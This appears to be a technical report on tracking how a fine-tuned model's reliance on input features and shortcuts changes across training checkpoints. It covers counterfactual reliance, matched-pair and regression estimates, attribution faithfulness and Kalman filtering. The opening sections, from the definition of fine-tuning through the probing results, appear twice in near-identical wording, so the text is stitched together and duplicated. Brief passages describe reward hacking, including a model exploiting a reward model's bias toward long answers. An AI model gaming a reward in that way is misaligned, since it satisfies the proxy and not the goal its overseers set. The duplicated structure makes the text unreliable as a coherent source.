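# Tracking a model's changing reliance on features across training checkpoints with state-space methods

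## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data. A developer trains this pretrained network on a smaller set of examples for one particular job, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) over many small steps. Developers usually save copies of the network during the run, called checkpoints. A series of checkpoints is a record of how the model's behaviour changed.

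The parts of the input that drive a model's answer can change during training. A model may begin by responding to what a text says and end up responding mostly to some incidental mark on it, while its accuracy barely changes. State-space methods, of which the Kalman filter is the best known, use a series of noisy measurements to estimate a hidden quantity that changes over time. Here the hidden quantity would be the model's reliance on a feature, with one measurement per checkpoint. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a filter for fine-tuning checkpoints, although each component has its own literature.

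### Features and the counterfactual

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, and collects many of the training reviews from a fan site whose software adds the tag "FilmClub" to every post. Fans mostly praise the films they write about, so the tag tends to go with a positive label in the training data. The tag is a feature of the input, meaning a property that somebody can name and vary, here by adding or deleting it. The word "dull" and the opinion the review conveys are also features. For an image classifier, a feature might be the background of the photograph, and for a chatbot, it might be the opinion a user states before asking a question.

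The classifier relies on the tag to the extent that its output changes when the tag changes and the rest of the review stays as it was. This is a counterfactual question: would the same review have received a different answer without the tag? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of the case where the answer is always no. They write X(z) for the input that would have existed had some property Z taken the value z, with all else fixed, and they call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. Reliance is then the size of the departure from that condition. For the tag, at checkpoint t, a simple version is:

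R(t) = average over reviews of [P(positive) with the tag − P(positive) for the same review without it]

A lukewarm review that scores 0.85 with the tag and 0.55 without it contributes 0.30 to the average. An R(t) of zero is a slightly weaker condition than invariance, since the tag could raise some reviews' scores and lower others by amounts that cancel.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran an experiment much like this example in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 film reviews, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, which changed 0.3% of the training set. Then they swapped the names in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actor and 54% with the actor inserted into negative training reviews. The corresponding swap in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to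 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained an inserted name, the model misclassified every test review whose actor had been inserted into training reviews of the opposite sentiment.

Changing one feature of a review while leaving the rest as it was can be hard. Deleting a tag affects nothing else, but replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant", an edit Veitch and colleagues discuss, also changes the likely genre of the film. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to rewrite sentences to remove a given surface pattern while keeping the meaning, and they concede that no such edit can hold every other property fixed. The meaning of the result also depends on which properties the experimenter chooses to hold fixed. On two sentiment datasets, they tested 13 words or phrases that strongly predicted the label, and removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly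 changed the classifier's output. This result, from one model and one training run, is compatible with a classifier that responds to the opinion however it is worded. Edits that reversed the opinion would test whether the classifier does respond to it.

### Reliance, encoding and expression

A network can encode a feature without using it. A network encodes a feature if someone can read the feature from its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, typically by training a small classifier on them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether encoding implies use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A small classifier could still read tense from the models' sentence representations with up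 to about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was about as accurate on models trained with mixed tenses.

Intervening on a larger model shows a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* took a classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the classifier down into finer internal features.

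## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data. A developer gives this pretrained network a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) over many small steps. Developers usually save frozen copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and a series of them records how the model's behaviour changed.

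The parts of the input that drive a model's answer can change during training. A model may at first respond to what a text says and later respond mostly to some incidental mark on it, while its accuracy barely changes. State-space methods, the best known of which is the Kalman filter, use a sequence of noisy measurements to estimate a hidden quantity that changes over time. Here the hidden quantity would be the model's reliance on a feature, with one measurement per checkpoint. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a filter for fine-tuning checkpoints, although researchers have studied its components separately.

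### Features and the counterfactual

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and many of its training reviews come from a fan site whose software adds the tag "FilmClub" to every post. Fans mostly praise the films they write about, so the tag tends to go with a positive label in the training data. The tag is a feature of the input, meaning a property that someone can name and vary, here by adding or deleting it. The word "dull" and the opinion the review conveys are also features. For an image classifier, a feature might be the background of the photograph, and for a chatbot, it might be the opinion a user states before asking a question.

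The classifier relies on the tag to the extent that its output changes when the tag changes and the rest of the review stays as it was. This is a counterfactual question: would the same review have received a different answer without the tag? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of the case where the answer is always no. They write X(z) for the input that would have existed had some property Z taken the value z, with all else fixed, and they call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. Reliance is then the size of the departure from that condition. For the tag, at checkpoint t, a simple version is:

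R(t) = average over reviews of [P(positive) with the tag − P(positive) for the same review without it]

A lukewarm review that scores 0.85 with the tag and 0.55 without it contributes 0.30 to the average. An R(t) of zero is a slightly weaker condition than invariance, since the tag could raise some reviews' scores and lower others' by amounts that cancel.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran an experiment similar to this example in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about 25,000 film reviews, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. These insertions changed only 0.3% of the training set. Then they swapped the names in the test reviews. On positive reviews, the model was right 84% of the time with the original actor and 54% with the actor it had seen in negative reviews. On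 negative reviews, the matching swap lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews had an inserted name, the model misclassified every test review that named the actor associated with the opposite sentiment.

Keeping the rest of the review unchanged can be difficult. Deleting a tag changes nothing else, but replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant", one of the edits that Veitch and colleagues discuss, also changes the film's likely genre. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to rewrite sentences to remove a given surface pattern while keeping the meaning, and they acknowledge that no such edit can hold every other property fixed.

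The meaning of a result also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. On two sentiment datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns that strongly predicted the label, and removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed the classifier's output. This result, from one architecture and one random seed, is compatible with a classifier that responds to the opinion however it is worded. Testing whether the classifier responds to the opinion itself would require an edit that reversed it.

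### Reliance, encoding and expression

A network can encode a feature without using it. A network encodes a feature if someone can read the feature from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, typically by training a small classifier on them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether encoding implies use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A small classifier could still read tense from the models' sentence representations with up to about 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was about the same for models trained on mixed tenses.

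Interventions on a larger model support the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a classifier that reads "true" or "false" from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and breaks the classifier down into finer internal features. Switching off the features that both the classifier and the model's behaviour depended on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off an equal number that only the classifier depended on flipped 6%, and switching off a random set flipped 1%.

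Besides encoding a feature or relying on it, a model can express it, meaning that the feature appears in the model's output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues distinguish reliance from expression in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a November 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. They also count a concept's presence in the activations as expression, but here the term covers only outputs, to keep it separate from encoding. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has to rely on the harmfulness of the request, but its reply should contain nothing harmful.

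They also separated reliance from encoding experimentally. They fine-tuned an image model on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background, land or water, correlates with the type of bird. They made the correlation perfect in the training data and penalized the model for using the background. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. Under some penalties, a detector fixed before training could still identify the background from the layer almost perfectly. Other penalties removed the background information from the layer, so low reliance alone doesn't show whether the layer still encodes the background.

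### Core features, shortcuts and proxies

For the review classifier, the core feature, which the developer intends the model to use for the task, is the opinion in the text. The tag is spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but carries none during deployment. The FilmClub tag meets this definition if it helps to predict the training labels of sarcastic or garbled reviews, for example, and stops helping once the classifier is used on a site without a fan club.

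A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, someone sorting birds by habitat would treat the background as the relevant feature and the bird's shape as a distraction.

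Many spurious correlations never become shortcuts. In the sentence-pair task, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface patterns that predicted the label. BERT, an older Google language model, used nine of them, and the closely related RoBERTa used six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, yet neither model used it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a particular model relies on it.

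In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two images, with the lower one as the core feature and the upper one as a perfectly correlated spurious feature. With handwritten digits above pictures of clothing, the network scored 99.95% on validation data but 50.75%, about chance, after they blanked out the digits. With photographs of aeroplanes and cars on top, which are harder to learn than the clothing, it scored 99.12%, and 98.95% after they blanked out the photographs. A network's reliance on a feature thus depends both on how well the feature predicts the label and on how easily the network can extract the feature, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls the feature's availability.

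A proxy is a measurable quantity that the training objective uses in place of the real goal, and training can raise it without advancing that goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some baseline behaviour, which rules out measures that never tracked the goal. Their example is traffic control, where average speed tracks shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the baseline. In the review classifier, accuracy on labelled reviews is a proxy for reading opinions correctly, and the classifier can use the tag to raise its accuracy without getting better at reading opinions.

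### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Developers normally watch validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples they kept out of training. If those examples came from the same source as the training data, the tag predicts their labels too. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 reviews and the tag agrees with the label in 900 of them.

| Validation reviews | Number | Correct at checkpoint A | Correct at checkpoint B |
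|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive, with tag | 450 | 405 | 441 |
| Positive, no tag | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| Negative, with tag | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| Negative, no tag | 450 | 405 | 441 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both checkpoints score 90%. Checkpoint A calls 90% of positive reviews positive, whether or not they carry the tag. Checkpoint B calls 98% of tagged positive reviews positive but only 18% of untagged ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. The gap is also 80 points among negative reviews, where Checkpoint B calls 82% of tagged reviews and 2% of untagged ones positive. If tagged and untagged reviews with the same label are otherwise alike, that gap is the model's reliance on the tag, measured in answers instead of probabilities.

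The same counts give the model's reliance on the opinion. With the tag held constant, changing the review from negative to positive raises the share of "positive" answers by 80 points at A and only 16 at B. Reliance on the tag and reliance on the opinion have therefore both changed, but they need not always change together. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) likewise treats the promotion of spurious features and the degradation of core ones as separate processes. On a new site where the tag appears at random, A would still score 90% and B would fall to 58%.

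The only evidence against B comes from the 100 reviews where tag and label disagree, and overall accuracy dilutes it. If the correlation had been perfect, there would have been no such reviews, and the validation set could not have distinguished the two checkpoints. One remedy is to build a test set with the correlation reversed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports such a test for Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, after fine-tuning on reviews in which any mention of ambiance was paired with a high score. A reversed test exposes a shortcut, but its single accuracy figure combines reliance on the shortcut with skill at the task.

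Differences this large do occur between real models with similar accuracy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the sentence-pair task, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Validation accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs for which relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Because the study compared the final models from separate runs, it shows that accuracy can conceal a difference in reliance, but not how often it conceals a change within one run.

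### When the feature is in the output

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If answers with some property score higher, the model will tend to produce more of that property. This growing expression is easy to confuse with growing reliance, partly because the same property can be both expressed and relied on. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers. The reward model relies on length as an input feature, while the model under training produces length in its answers.

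Expression can also change across checkpoints. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotionally difficult conversations, reports reply length at five checkpoints on the same 213 scenarios. Before training, replies grew steadily from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth. By step 180, they peaked at 122 characters in the third turn and then shortened. The measurements are well run, but they don't vary any feature of the input, so they don't estimate how much the model relies on one.

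OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where both expression and reliance can be measured. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI tracked the mention rate over training with and without the Nerdy instruction in the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Each rate measures expression, and the contrast between them measures reliance on the instruction. How reliance changes over training depends on whether the contrast is a difference or a ratio. Suppose mentions went from 2% to 4% of answers with the instruction and from 0.2% to 0.4% without it (invented figures). The difference doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, but the ratio stays at ten to one, so a claim that reliance drifted needs to specify the scale.

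Sampling error adds to the difficulty. In the table, checkpoint A wrongly calls 10% of the tagged negative reviews positive, but there are only 50 such reviews, and a rate near 10% on a random sample of 50 has a standard error of about four percentage points. If a later checkpoint gave 16%, the increase might be the start of a shift toward B's rate, or it might be sampling error. Saving and testing more checkpoints takes storage and computing time, and each new measurement has its own error. A developer therefore has to estimate how reliance changes over a whole training run from a limited number of noisy measurements.

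## How can reliance be measured at a single checkpoint?

The most direct way to measure reliance is to edit the feature in the input and run the model again. Other methods use the model's gradients or activations. These methods can avoid editing every input, but they may measure something other than reliance.

### Matched pairs

Take n reviews from a probe set, the fixed collection of test inputs that every checkpoint receives. Make two copies of each review, one with the FilmClub tag and one without, and let dᵢ be the difference between the model's two scores for review i. The estimate and its standard error are:

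R̂ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ  SE = (standard deviation of the dᵢ) / √n

The estimate is unbiased if the edit changes nothing else that the model responds to and if the probe reviews resemble the reviews the developer cares about.

A cruder design, which uses different reviews in the two arms and records only the share that the model calls positive, gives a first estimate of how many reviews this takes. A share p measured on n reviews has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.25/n when p is near one half. The difference between two independent shares therefore has variance of about 0.5/n and a standard error of about √(0.5/n), which is 0.1 with 50 reviews per arm and 0.01 with 5,000. If the tag raises the share from 45% to 55%, 50 reviews per arm are too few to distinguish the effect from zero, while 5,000 put it between about 8 and 12 percentage points.

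Using the same reviews in both arms reduces the standard error. Suppose the tag changes 12% of answers from negative to positive, changes 2% from positive to negative and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean difference is still 0.10, but its variance is (0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²)/n = 0.13/n. The standard error falls to about 0.05 with 50 reviews and 0.005 with 5,000, a reduction that would take nearly four times as many reviews without pairing.

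A frozen classifier gives the same review essentially the same score every time, so this error comes from the choice of reviews. Checkpoints measured on the same probe set share some of this error, so part of it cancels when the developer subtracts one checkpoint's estimate from another's.

### Finding features to test

To build a matched pair, someone must first name the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava automated that step in UNMASK. They gave GPT-4o training examples without labels and had it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For the sentence-pair task it proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers kept patterns that raised the odds of some label by at least half, first in one sample and again in a held-out one, and selected ten.

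They then screened the models without editing anything. For each pattern, they took examples that contained it but had a different label from the one it usually accompanies. A pattern passed if the model chose the usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

After the screen, they ran matched pairs, using GPT-4o to rewrite examples without the pattern. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label still applied. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points, with p below 0.01. Only nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa passed this test, so the screen alone would have overstated what the models relied on. Removing word overlap between the two sentences had the largest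 effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points.

A human reviewer read 100 of the edits and found that 94 preserved the label and 98 removed the pattern. The run cost about $10 in fees. The same edits served both models and every random seed, and they could also serve every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run.

The estimated effects are more useful to a tracker than the pass-or-fail verdicts based on them. The pattern that multiplied the odds of its label by ten, which both models supposedly ignored, had only 27 usable pairs. Removing it lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points from removing negation words, which passed the test with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava put the power of the 27-pair test, its chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, at 0.34, so failing it is weak evidence that either model does not rely on the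 pattern.

On a second task, judging whether online comments are toxic, all ten selected patterns passed. But when a comment contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together, so the measured change can exceed any one pattern's contribution. When the researchers removed patterns one at a time, one no longer passed for BERT. The largest fall, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier arguably should notice, so the size of a model's reliance on a feature doesn't show whether that feature is a shortcut.

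### Designed regression

An experimenter can measure several features together by varying all of them over the probe set and regressing the model's score, or its logit (the score before conversion to a probability), on the features. Let xᵢⱼ be +1 if input i has feature j and −1 if it doesn't:

sᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + εᵢ

Each β is a reliance coefficient. With the N inputs as the rows of a matrix X, including a column of ones for β₀, the least-squares estimate and its covariance are:

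β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀs  Cov(β̂) = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

Here σ² is the variance of the errors εᵢ, and the experimenter estimates it from the residuals. The covariance formula assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance.

A full factorial design includes every combination of the features equally often. For any two features, the product of their columns is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, so the products sum to zero. XᵀX therefore equals N times the identity matrix. Each coefficient is half the difference between the average scores with and without the feature. Its variance is σ²/N, and its error is uncorrelated with the errors of the other coefficients.

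If the four combinations of tag and label for checkpoint B in the earlier table have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.40 for the tag and 0.08 for the opinion. Doubling them gives the gaps of 80 and 16 points. The tag and the label had a correlation of 0.8 in the original validation set, so each coefficient's variance there would be 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times as large for the same number of reviews and the same σ².

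Adding products of features to the regression as extra columns would reveal interactions, such as a tag that matters only in short reviews. In a full factorial design, these columns are also uncorrelated with the rest. But each added feature doubles the number of versions needed of each review, so three features need eight versions and ten need 1,024. Experimenters usually run a chosen fraction of a large design and accept that they can't separate some interactions from the effects of single features.

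Versions of the same review also share its peculiarities, which violates the regression's assumption of independent errors. Giving each review its own intercept removes the shared part. With a single feature, the regression then gives exactly the matched-pair estimate.

### Attribution

Attribution methods score the parts of an input by their contribution to an output. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output S changes as one number in the input changes slightly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's score is the sum over its list. Two common versions are:

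Gradient × input: Aⱼ = xⱼ · ∂S/∂xⱼ

Integrated gradients: Aⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

The baseline x̄ is an input that represents the absence of information, often all zeros. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it can misjudge the effect of deleting a tag, which is a large change. Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x is 1 with the tag and 0 without. Adding the tag raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, an effect of 0.38, but gradient × input at x = 1 gives 0.21. If further training raises the coefficient from 2 to 5, the true effect grows to 0.49, but gradient × input falls to 0.03 because the curve has flattened.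 A tracker using gradient × input would therefore show reliance falling when it had risen. Integrated gradients gives the right answer at both checkpoints in this one-feature case, as does gradient × input on the logit, which is linear here. Real networks are also nonlinear before the logit, so gradient × input can still be wrong there.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to gradients in general, that they predict the effect of a real edit only if the model is roughly linear over an edit of that size. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) give the next term in the approximation as ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the input and H describes how the gradient changes with the input. In an ordinary network, H can be so large that an imperceptible edit to the input drastically alters the attributions.

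Methods that remove words, or follow a path from a baseline, run the model on inputs it may never have been trained on, such as an all-zero input or a sentence with most of its words missing. Its response to these inputs may be weak evidence of how it processes normal text.

### Ablating an internal direction

An experimenter can also intervene partway through the network. Let z be the activations at some layer, v a direction of length one that represents the feature, and s(z) the output that the remaining layers compute. Ablation deletes the part of z that lies along v and measures the change:

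A(z) = s(z) − s(z − (z·v)v)

If the remaining layers are linear with weights w, this equals (z·v)(w·v), so it is zero when w has no component along v. Fel and colleagues also describe a gentler version, which replaces the component along v with the one from another input.

The result depends on the choice of v. For the bird photographs, Fel and colleagues showed the network 64 birds, each on land and on water, and used the average difference between the activations as v. In their training experiments, this direction worked better than one from an activation classifier. The classifier's direction is the one that best separates the two cases, but the activations may not actually move along it.

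The direction that encodes a feature can also shift during training. When the network was penalised for using the background along a fixed direction, it came to encode the background along another. Without the penalty the direction hardly moved, but a tracker would still need to estimate it again at each checkpoint.

Even with a good v, ablation measures the network's use of an internal feature, which may differ from its reliance on the tag. Ablation will miss part of that reliance if information about the tag also travels along other directions, and may overstate it if v carries other information as well.

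The table shows how much computation each measurement needs at one checkpoint, starting from 1,000 reviews. A forward pass computes an output and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Measurement | Main assumption | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, one feature | The edit changes only that feature | 2,000 forward passes |
| Full factorial, three features | The features can vary independently, and the regression includes the interactions that matter | 8,000 forward passes |
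| Gradient × input | The output is nearly linear over the size of the edit | 1,000 forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | The baseline represents absence, and the model responds normally along the path | 50,000 forward and backward passes |
| Ablation | The direction carries the feature and little else | 2,000 forward passes, plus pairs to estimate the direction |

The gradient methods score every word at once, which makes them attractive when a developer has no list of suspects.

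### Are attributions faithful?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls an attribution faithful if it predicts how the model responds to interventions that training has prepared it for. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier, weaker requirement, that an attribution should depend on what the model has learned. In one test they randomised a trained image classifier's weights layer by layer, and in another they trained classifiers on shuffled labels. They then compared the resulting attribution maps with those from the normally trained classifier.

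Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird after much of the network was random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those from the trained network. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map measures reliance correctly, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

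The test results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed too on these tasks, and the maps highlighted the right object. It may have failed earlier partly because the only prominent object in those images was also the relevant one.

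A more demanding test plants a shortcut and checks whether explanations expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs with a planted text tag, stripe pattern or background blur. To find which models used the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the shortcut's class and measured the percentage that moved into that class. They classed models above 85% as relying on the shortcut and models below 10% as normal. They then judged the explanations against these results, which came from what was in effect a matched-pair test.

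They scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 for models that didn't. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't. A tracker built on that measure could hardly distinguish no reliance from heavy reliance. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blur, and when the inspected images lacked the tag or stripes, the maps didn't clearly show that anything was wrong.

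The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. Participants who didn't know about the possible signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation method they used. Among those who did know, only users of a method that tests for a named concept rejected them. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), also found that a map could reflect a planted background without leading people to reliable decisions.

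Results for language models vary widely. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested two kinds of attribution on seven models. One uses gradients, and the other uses attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. They kept the 20% of words with the highest scores, removed the rest and checked how well the original prediction was preserved. They then repeated the test with 50 random sets of words. In 18 of 56 settings, the attributed words preserved the prediction less well than random words usually did. Most of these failures involved gradients, which sometimes gave the top score to words such as "a".

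The results also depended on how the researchers removed words. For one Llama model, the words chosen by attention beat 86% of the random sets when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. Some settings gave strong results under both methods; for instance, the words chosen by gradients for another Llama model on a sentence-pair task beat 97% and 90% of the random sets. A developer therefore can't assume that a method validated on one model and dataset will work on another.

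Attributions to internal features have similar limits. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features with the effect of strengthening or weakening each feature. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by removing it in many combinations with others. SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not significantly predict its direction.

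Methods that look for patterns across many examples may work better. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) planted five spurious sounds in training data, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. An automated search for recurring concepts in the explanations identified three clearly and the fourth vaguely, with no false alarms. This is a better result on unknown shortcuts than the 2022 study's, but it comes from only a handful of cases.

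A tracker needs attributions to rise and fall with reliance, and two studies suggest that they can. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training images from one class. As the share of patched images in that class grew, the classifier made more errors on patched test images, and more of the pixels with the highest attribution scores fell inside the patch.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions by their average attribution and compares the audited model's ranking with those of two reference models. One reference model learned the same task from balanced data, and the other learned to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The correlations between rankings changed with the strength of the planted association. The method requires someone to name the attribute, and the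 paper describes its evidence as correlational.

Before relying on attributions, a developer could adapt a test from *Hide and Seek* (2026). The test raises the prevalence of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and correlates the attributions with the model's measured dependence on the shortcut.

### Bias and the filter

Any of these measurements at checkpoint t has the form:

y(t) = R(t) + b(t) + e(t)

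Here e(t) is random error that averages to zero, and b(t) is bias, the error that would remain even with unlimited probe inputs. Once the effect of its starting guess has faded, a filter's estimate is a weighted average of the measurements, with weights that sum to one, so it can reduce e(t) but leaves a constant bias unchanged. For example, if an imperfect edit adds 0.05 to every measurement, and 5,000 reviews per arm give a standard error of 0.01, the bias is five times the standard error.

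A constant bias doesn't affect the measured changes between checkpoints, but the filter can't separate a bias that changes during training from drift in reliance, because it receives only the sum R(t) + b(t). The flattening curve in the gradient × input example produces such a bias, which goes from −0.17 to −0.46 as the classifier grows more confident. Matched pairs at a few widely spaced checkpoints would reveal this bias, because the gap between the two measurements would widen.

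## How does a Kalman filter turn separate measurements into a trajectory?

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of a hidden quantity. At each checkpoint it predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual result, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that result. Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimation of Time-Varying Regression Coefficients* (Sarris, 1973) applied it to regression coefficients that change over time, the use relevant to this report.

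### A model of changing reliance

Texts on filtering use the letter R for the variance of measurement error. From here on, bₜ therefore stands for the model's reliance on a feature at checkpoint t, and the measurements have no bias. The simplest state-space model has two equations:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + wₜ  (wₜ has mean zero and variance Q)

yₜ = bₜ + vₜ  (vₜ has mean zero and variance R)

In the first equation, the true reliance at one checkpoint equals the true reliance at the previous one plus a random change wₜ, whose variance Q is called the process noise. In the second, the measurement yₜ equals the true reliance plus an error vₜ, whose variance R is called the measurement noise. All the changes and errors are independent of one another.

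Econometricians call this the local level model, or random walk plus noise. The statistician James Durbin says it is meant to represent a series that has no trend or seasonal pattern but whose level may vary. If Q is zero, reliance never changes and every measurement estimates the same number. Measurements are exact when R is zero, so the filter has no noise to remove.

Setting the variance Q to 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.10, so reliance typically moves by about 0.10 between checkpoints. Independent changes partly cancel, so the typical displacement after 25 checkpoints is 0.50 rather than 2.5. The random-walk model assumes that changes have no preferred direction, which makes the current reliance the best forecast of the next. This assumption is weak but often wrong, because reliance may move the same way for many checkpoints while the network learns a shortcut. The random-walk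 model also ignores the limits on reliance, which is a difference between two probabilities and must lie between −1 and 1.

### Predict and update

Let mₜ be the estimate of reliance after checkpoint t's measurement, and Cₜ the variance of its error. Before the next measurement arrives, the filter predicts that reliance will stay at mₜ₋₁, but with more uncertainty, because reliance may have changed in the meantime:

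Pₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + Q

Then the measurement comes in. The innovation uₜ is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and its variance Sₜ includes both the uncertainty of the prediction and the error of the measurement:

uₜ = yₜ − mₜ₋₁  Sₜ = Pₜ + R

The filter adds a fraction Kₜ of the innovation, the Kalman gain, to the old estimate:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + Kₜuₜ  Kₜ = Pₜ/(Pₜ + R)  Cₜ = (1 − Kₜ)Pₜ

The gain K is the weight on the measurement that minimizes the variance of the estimate's error. With weight 1 − K on the prediction, that variance is (1 − K)²P + K²R, and setting its derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = P/(P + R). The gain is near 1 when the measurement is precise (R is small compared with P) and near 0 when it is rough.

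In *Local Level Model*, Koopman (2016) instead derives the same equations by assuming that the changes and errors are normally distributed and working out the distribution of the hidden level given all the measurements so far. This distribution has mean mₜ and variance Cₜ. If the changes and errors aren't normally distributed, the filter is still the best linear estimator as long as Q and R are correct, but a nonlinear estimator might do better.

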